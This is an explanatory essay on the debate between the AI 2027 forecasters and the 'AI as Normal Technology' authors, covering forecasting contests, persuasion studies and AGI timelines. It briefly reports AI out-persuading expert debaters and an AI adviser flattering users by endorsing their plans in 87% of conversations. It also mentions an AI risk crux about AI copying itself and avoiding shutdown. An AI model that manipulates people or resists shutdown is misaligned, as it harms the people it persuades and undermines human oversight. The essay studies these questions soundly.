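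In AI 2027's scenario for 2026, a leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion, and by the end of the year AI makes algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast. Even with a full set of 2026 results, the authors do not expect to know with high confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

### The joint predictions

The forecast that most benchmarks would soon saturate is on course. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by nine points between April and December 2025, and by 2026 Kapoor and his colleagues had published a paper called *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. The signatories count a benchmark as saturated once AI reaches the level of human experts, but not everyone uses that definition. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI systems were level with the human experts on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting, but said the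 test was not saturated because AI could still improve beyond that point.

The evidence up to early 2026 also fits the forecast that AI would speed up research, but not dramatically. METR's trial found a slowdown, but Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project takes the survey to imply a much smaller gain for research as a whole, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Most such figures come from people's impressions of their own work, which METR's trial suggests are unreliable. The figures are also too old to describe the systems of late 2026.

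The forecast that AI would not work alone for long periods looks doubtful. In the run of the forecasting model that matches *AI 2027*, AI can complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, the measured length of tasks AI could complete was on that path. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little help.

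A time horizon, however, measures how long a task takes a skilled person, and the AI system may finish much sooner. An AI system can also run for a long time while mostly waiting, as in the app-store experiment. At 80% reliability, it still fails one task in five, and the tasks are in software, where a computer can often check the result. The prediction could still hold for most jobs, but it is hard to defend for programming.

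AI's progress in mathematics casts doubt on the prediction about scientific discovery. The forecaster who wrote Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) used to think that language models were poor at finding insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he changed his mind because they can now solve important open problems in mathematics. As an example of forecasters underestimating AI, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The example implies that Alexander regards one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, as solved.

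Whether the prediction has failed depends on what "independently" means. If it means that an AI system solves a problem that people have chosen, and if mathematics counts as science, then the prediction has probably failed more than two years early. The prediction still stands if the system must also decide what is worth investigating and carry the project through. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell well short of that. Mathematics is also the easiest field for AI to solve problems in, because checking a proof doesn't require waiting for an experiment.

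The forecast about flights and shopping runs to the end of 2029, so it is too early to judge it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip on the travel site Expedia, but few people came to use it regularly. A year later, agents still had odd gaps in their abilities. An agent from the forecasting company Preseen interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. But according to Telling the Future, whose author works with the company, such agents still can't read some web pages that any person can read, often because the pages depend on JavaScript, the code that runs inside a browser. That weakness would sometimes prevent an agent from booking a flight.

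### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, leaving little room to improve on good forecasters. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that better polling, for example, can raise this limit.

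On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winner on his own in less than 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the middle of the contest, the site's own users gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win it, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

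The Cup is, however, a loose test of the prediction. Its questions ranged from limits on data centres to a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. The human entrants competed as individuals and were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The scoring rewarded whoever was closest to the truth for longest, which suits a program that can reread the news every hour. Luck can also have a large effect on a contest of about fifty questions, and Telling the Future compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

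In a stricter comparison between January and April 2026, Metaculus matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on 99 questions. A score of zero means the teams were equal, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The professionals still looked stronger individually, since nine of the ten finished ahead of every bot.

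The third test is ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The institute noted that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how those people would do on newer questions.

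Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, which are more accurate. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market's price for each question, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a Financial Times test on American interest rates, an AI system did no better than the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market data.

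Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's professionals, saying they have led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. Since the spring 2026 match, the results no longer support that claim.

| Words of the prediction | Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Metaculus team match, spring 2026 | ForecastBench, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained humans" | Anyone could enter | Ten professionals | Superforecasters, last asked in 2024 |
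| Teams of humans | No | Yes | No; they worked largely alone |
| Geopolitical events | Some of the questions | Some of the questions | Some of the questions |
| "Meaningfully outperform" | AI came first, second and fifth | People narrowly ahead; could be chance | No clear difference |

The team match is the closest test of the prediction as worded, and AI did not outperform people at all in it. Taken literally, the prediction has held so far, but it is in doubt because the gap shrank from 20 points to about one in roughly a year. That February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

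The clause about tools could make the prediction impossible to disprove. Many human forecasters already use AI for research, and one at the forecasting company Mantic treats his firm's system as another expert to consult. A team that is free to copy a bot's answer can hardly do much worse than the bot. For the prediction to be testable, "simple automated tools" has to mean something like a spreadsheet or a program that averages the team's estimates.

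Critics of the prediction have used looser terms. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than most trained people working without AI. Beating a well-regarded forecasting site on a representative set of questions would also count. Khoja's forecast could come true without disproving Narayanan and Kapoor's, because an AI system might beat most trained individuals and still only match a good team.

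### How much room is there above the best forecasters?

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but calls this prediction "a great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. If AI goes far beyond that level, he thinks similar gains in other skills become a serious concern. In July 2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. By autumn he considered AI equal to or better than top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published a response to the 2026 results.

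In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass people at about 70%. The argument against his view starts from a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on box office revenue. These small margins suggest that little predictable information was left to find.

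Alexander answers that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches even. He compares Brier scores, which measure error by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who says 70% about an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Experts beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.04 in the football data, while the professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, beat them by 0.13. World affairs are therefore more predictable than football, though this doesn't show that anyone can do better than the professionals.

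To estimate how much AI forecasters could still improve, he uses a scale on which the professionals score about 35, the best AI systems about 30, and a perfect forecaster about 100. Three analogies, including one with the progress of chess programs since they first beat the world champion, suggest that AI might level off at 56, 65 or 85. He estimates that if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that will happen, forecasters at those levels would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%.

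Those numbers rest on rough guesses, as he says himself. By those numbers, even an AI system far above any human would move a typical forecast by only 4 to 12 points. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large an advantage has to be to count as "meaningful", so if AI has a modest lead in 2028, each side might claim that it was right. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander extrapolates too readily, and that he would also give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if forecasting turned out to have a natural limit.

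The contests also leave out some of the questions governments most want answered. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget, and forecasts over decades. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions. The institute is now studying them with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

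### Can AI talk people into acting against their own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is the same claim applied to persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published the largest comparison so far of AI with skilled persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

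In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After two sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, 43 of the debaters returned for a second experiment.

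| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the estimates was reliably higher than the AI's. This is clear evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuasion.

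The rest of their sentence is harder to judge, because people who change their opinion about a policy may not act on it. Another paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money. But AI's effect on people's opinions did not predict its effect on their actions, so the debating results alone are weak evidence about behaviour.

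The last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did measure an action, donating real money to Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to donate as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Giving money away is against the donors' self-interest in the narrowest sense, but many donors are glad to have given. The prediction seems to refer to something closer to sending one's savings to a swindler, which people regret.

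AI advice does not always change people's decisions, either. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Those who first discussed the choice with ChatGPT planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human one, but the differences in planned donations could be due to chance.

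The two results are compatible because the advisers had different instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade, while Maier and colleagues asked theirs only for advice. Maier's AI mostly went along with what people already wanted, endorsing their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When asked directly what to do with the £97, the same model gave all of it to charity twenty times out of twenty, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37.

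Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why AI wins. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This partly supports Narayanan, who told Kokotajlo that there is probably a limit to how persuasive any text can be. But speed and volume are part of what an AI system can do, and they were enough to win in a text conversation. The canvassers in the experiments could also only type, whereas their usual work may depend on being heard or seen.

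A direct test would give participants something of value and compare how well AI systems and experienced salespeople could persuade them to swap it for something plainly worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) comes closer than most research, tracking both beliefs and behaviour. It notes that earlier work mainly studied what people in Britain and the United States thought about public policy. Until someone compares AI with trained people in this way, the prediction is in doubt but not refuted.

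### What happens once the capability exists

Nobody can yet confirm or refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast, that transformative effects will take decades. OpenAI's revenue, which exceeded *AI 2027*'s prediction, shows that customers are paying for AI, but not that firms have reorganised their work around it. Forecasting is a small case to watch, because AI has only just caught up with experts at it and AI forecasts are already cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch and had it in five minutes.

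Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can move fast when they expect to make money, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic has also worked for the British government and advises a large American company on future regulation. This fits Alexander's claim that the boldest users set the pace. But *Telling the Future* suggests that the real difficulty may be working out how to use accurate forecasts, the kind of slow adjustment Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

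Alexander is pessimistic about how much AI forecasts will improve politics. He writes that people already carry an AI system in their pocket that could correct their mistakes, and they don't consult it. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement has funded, at 1% and 2.2%, he says he decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at.

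The most spectacular success came from one of Preseen's founders, who used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. When Alexander asked whether he could multiply the money by as much again, the founder said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on the site and other people's AI systems had begun to compete for the rest.

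## Did the debates and the joint statement narrow the dispute?

Between November 2024 and autumn 2026, the two camps agreed on a list of policies and probably came to understand each other's reasoning better. They made less progress in agreeing on what their terms mean. The AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts towards the slower view in 2025 and partway back in 2026, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the debates.

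### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

AI Futures Project keeps a dated record of when Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI, with reasons for most of the changes. Combined with the joint statement and the group's update of April 2026, it gives these medians:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (Starting point) |
| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 | Corrections to the forecasting model; evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
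| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure | Kokotajlo broadly agreed with another researcher's analysis |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events ran slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Neither the record nor the 2026 updates cover Larsen, whose median in the joint statement was 2033.

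A forecaster's median can move while the year they consider most likely stays the same. On AXRP, using figures from before the April update, Lifland said that the most likely year for AGI had not changed much for him and Kokotajlo and was still around 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers, including The Guardian, compared the old most likely year with new figures of a different kind. Their readers could easily have concluded that the group had pushed its forecast back further than it had.

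In 2026 the group concentrated on the automated coder, a milestone it expects before strong AGI. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because they concluded from new METR measurements that time horizons were doubling every four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half months (Lifland), instead of every five and a half. They also cited the growth of Claude Code, whose annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February, and gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner.

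Kokotajlo made one of the changes by judgement rather than measurement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change.

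The group's August update moved the dates slightly earlier again and added a simpler way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. The method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder's arrival in the spring of 2028.

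AI Futures Project found it encouraging that this method roughly agreed with two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They also raised their estimate of the pace of real progress relative to *AI 2027* from about 65% to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that the scenario got wrong.

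The gap between the two camps' forecasts has shrunk by only a year or two out of more than forty. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as the group's record assumes, Kokotajlo's median was about one year later in April 2026 than in April 2025, and Lifland's was about two years later. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about jobs implies that strong AGI will come after 2075, if at all.

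### Whose arguments changed the forecasts?

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, have changed their forecasts in response to other people. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. That August he gave his median as the end of 2029, a day after discussing timelines with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Lifland's median fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which he thinks was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

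On AXRP, Lifland credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, with finding problems in the group's forecasting model, which the group then adjusted. He accepted some of titotal's specific objections but rejected the broader argument that such forecasts have little value.

In its record and its 2026 updates, the group doesn't name Narayanan or Kapoor as a reason for any change. This is only weak evidence that the debates had no effect, since people don't always remember what persuaded them. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he made two of his earlier changes.

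The numbers changed more visibly in response to titotal's criticism than to Narayanan's, plausibly because titotal's was easier to incorporate into the model. A forecaster who accepts that a model contains a mistake can correct it and calculate a new date. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace depends on the world outside the laboratory, and it isn't obvious how to include that argument in a model of when AI companies will automate their own coding.

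The August forecasts did reflect some related concerns. Lifland allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model and guessed that including data shortages would make his forecast a little later. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in that update, worried about research steps that must happen in sequence, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles to cause delays of decades, so the two camps can take the same kind of obstacle seriously and still disagree widely about how much delay it will cause.

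### No new number from the normal technology authors

In November 2024, Narayanan put the probability of AGI by 2029 or 2030 at no more than 1%, and neither he nor Kapoor appears to have published a revised probability since. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected AI to have its effects over "decades, not months or years." Narayanan and Kapoor list their main essays up to August 2026 in *At a glance*, and none of the titles announces a change of view. One essay from June 2026 is called "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". In the title of a 2024 essay, they describe probabilities of existential risk from AI as too unreliable to inform policy, which may explain why they publish so few numbers.

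Their May 2026 comment about agents working for long periods suggests that they have revised their opinion of what AI agents can do. But AI as Normal Technology is consistent with rapid advances in capabilities, so they need not move their other forecasts earlier.

A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance should also think a large revision unlikely. Someone's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they consider each one. If Narayanan gives AGI by 2030 a 1% chance, he can give at most a 2% chance to seeing evidence that raises it to 50%, because 2% of 50% is already 1%. Kokotajlo's probability for the same date is near the middle of the scale, where ordinary news can move it a long way. The fact that only one side's numbers moved therefore doesn't mean that the other side wasn't listening.

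### One definition that both camps signed

The two camps' joint statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project has not adopted this definition in its own forecasts. Its 2026 updates instead predict AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. An AI system could meet that standard but not the joint statement's if it was too expensive or could not do physical work.

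The term "strong AGI" also covers more than one milestone. The signatories note in Asterisk that other people call it superintelligence, or just AGI. Lifland treats AGI and superintelligence as different milestones. He explained on AXRP that a superintelligence has to lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median human. His median forecasts at the time were 2035 for AGI and probably 2036 for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor still regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they might judge the same system differently in two workplaces.

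One outsider, theahura (2026), argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything a person can do, but better. A company could automate a task, theahura suggests, by paying enough people to let it record them doing the work and then training its next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but they dispute how fast this will happen and how much control people will keep. Two people could agree that AI will eventually be able to do every task and still disagree by fifty years about when. Recordings could help with skills that people can demonstrate, but they would not show how a hospital should reorganise its work or who should pay when an AI system makes a mistake.

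### A shared minimum on policy

The agreement on policy is more concrete, but part of it predates most of the debates. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both supported transparency laws in their 2024 conversation on Undark's podcast. The joint statement added more points of agreement, and five people signed it.

Since then, the camps have moved in different directions on measures beyond the list. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, apparently the scenario that Lifland described on AXRP while the group was still writing it. He said that, unlike *AI 2027*, it would be at least partly a recommendation. It would show the American government acting as the group hopes, and in it the group would work out what rules an international agreement on AI would need. The group says it can now also use its forecasting model to predict the effects of policies that limit computing power for AI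 development.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in May 2026 against extraordinary measures, which for them include acting before there is evidence of harm. A limit on computing power would probably count as one. So each camp can support the joint list, as it promised, and still oppose the other's main proposal.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) have also tried to turn disputes about AGI into policy that several sides could accept. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI systems, and if rival powers have security arrangements stable enough to make that possible. These conditions are much more general than the independent audits and whistleblower protections requested in the joint statement, so they may be easier to accept but harder to act on.

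### Why the normal technology authors would rather talk than write

Narayanan and Kapoor took part in eight to ten moderated conversations in the year before September 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call these more productive than exchanging rebuttals in Substack newsletters, because people understand each other much more easily when they talk directly. Speakers also feel freer to ask stupid questions, because the conversations stay private until they are edited for publication.

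Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of how written debate goes wrong is Alexander's reply about forecasting. They had meant people with tools and training, but he discussed the limits of evolved brains. They asked whether he thought they were claiming that a prehistoric savanna-dweller who travelled to the present could predict elections. After reading his reply several times, they still could not tell exactly where they disagreed with him. The exchange remained friendly, and each side praised the other's willingness to cooperate.

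The joint statement is better evidence of mutual understanding, because it gives both views and the reasons for them, and all five signatories approved the text. Alexander did not sign it. Nobody seems to have tested the understanding directly, for instance by asking each camp to write down the other's best arguments, so the belief that conversations work better rests largely on Narayanan and Kapoor's impression.

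The two camps would still disagree about some facts even if they understood each other's arguments perfectly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that they disagree about things people can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents. They want it to give early warning when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. They expect such results to test their claims about slow adoption much more severely than anything has so far.

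### How readers received the joint statement

The readers who commented on the statement in Asterisk welcomed it. One thanked the signatories for taking an argument away from people who say caution is pointless because the experts disagree.

Another reader praised the project but asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The reader also asked the AI 2027 authors to suppose that by 2027 AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, while people still have to supply the new ideas. Would AI still be a normal technology, or would this set off the acceleration that AI 2027 predicts?

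The signatories of the joint statement expect no dramatic speed-up in research before strong AGI, but the statement doesn't clearly define "dramatic". By Amdahl's law, automating 60–70% of the work can make research at most 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast. That is less than the fourfold speed-up in *AI 2027*, but many people would still call it dramatic.

Few named researchers outside the two camps seem to have responded in detail. Kapoor's CRUX team cites the joint statement as a sign of wide agreement about benchmarks, but Kapoor signed it himself. So it is hard to tell whether the statement persuaded anyone who did not already want the two sides to cooperate.

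### What happened when forecasters worked together for eight weeks

An earlier experiment tested more carefully whether long discussion can narrow a dispute about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. Lifland and others commented on the report.

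The 22 participants disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI, and included safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Many of them joined on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

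The participants argued on a private forum and read background material. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators intervened when a discussion became combative. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

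| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
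| AI causes one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed only slightly, and the discussions caused only part of the narrowing. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

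Misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group summarized the other's case fairly accurately. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, although some still felt misunderstood.

The strongest crux between the two groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its capabilities, which people often debate, were weak cruxes.

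Good near-term cruxes are hard to find because an event can narrow the gap between two forecasters on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose one forecaster gives an outcome a 40% chance and another gives it 2%, and both think a certain event has a 50% chance of happening first. If it happens, they move to 60% and 3%, a gap of 57 points. If it doesn't, they move to 20% and 1%, a gap of 19 points. The average gap is 38 points, the same as at the start.

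Members of the two camps looked for strong near-term disagreements at the CSET workshop and found none. Because they expect similar things over the next few years, events in that period are less likely to bring their views together. The nearest real test may come at the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's April median implies that AGI will probably have arrived by then, while Narayanan gave that at most a 1% chance.

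The comparison between the experiment and the exchange is imperfect. Both groups in the experiment expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking by 2100 and argued about whether this would end in catastrophe, whereas the two camps disagree about whether such AI will arrive in the next few decades. The forecasters also appear in the report under false names, so they could change their minds without embarrassment. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book, and Kokotajlo is known worldwide for *AI 2027*, so a change of mind would be more embarrassing for either side. On the other hand, the two camps had more time than the forecasters, and they had to produce a text that all of them could sign.

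Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said their beliefs had changed somewhat, 24% said they had not changed, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had not settled who was right but had learned when each theory held. Those scholars could run studies together, but the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps cannot test much of their disagreement until the 2030s.

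In the 2023 experiment, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. Kokotajlo also gives his peers' opinions some weight. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the part of coding uplift above 1 was doubling about every three and a half months, but in August 2026 he used a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.
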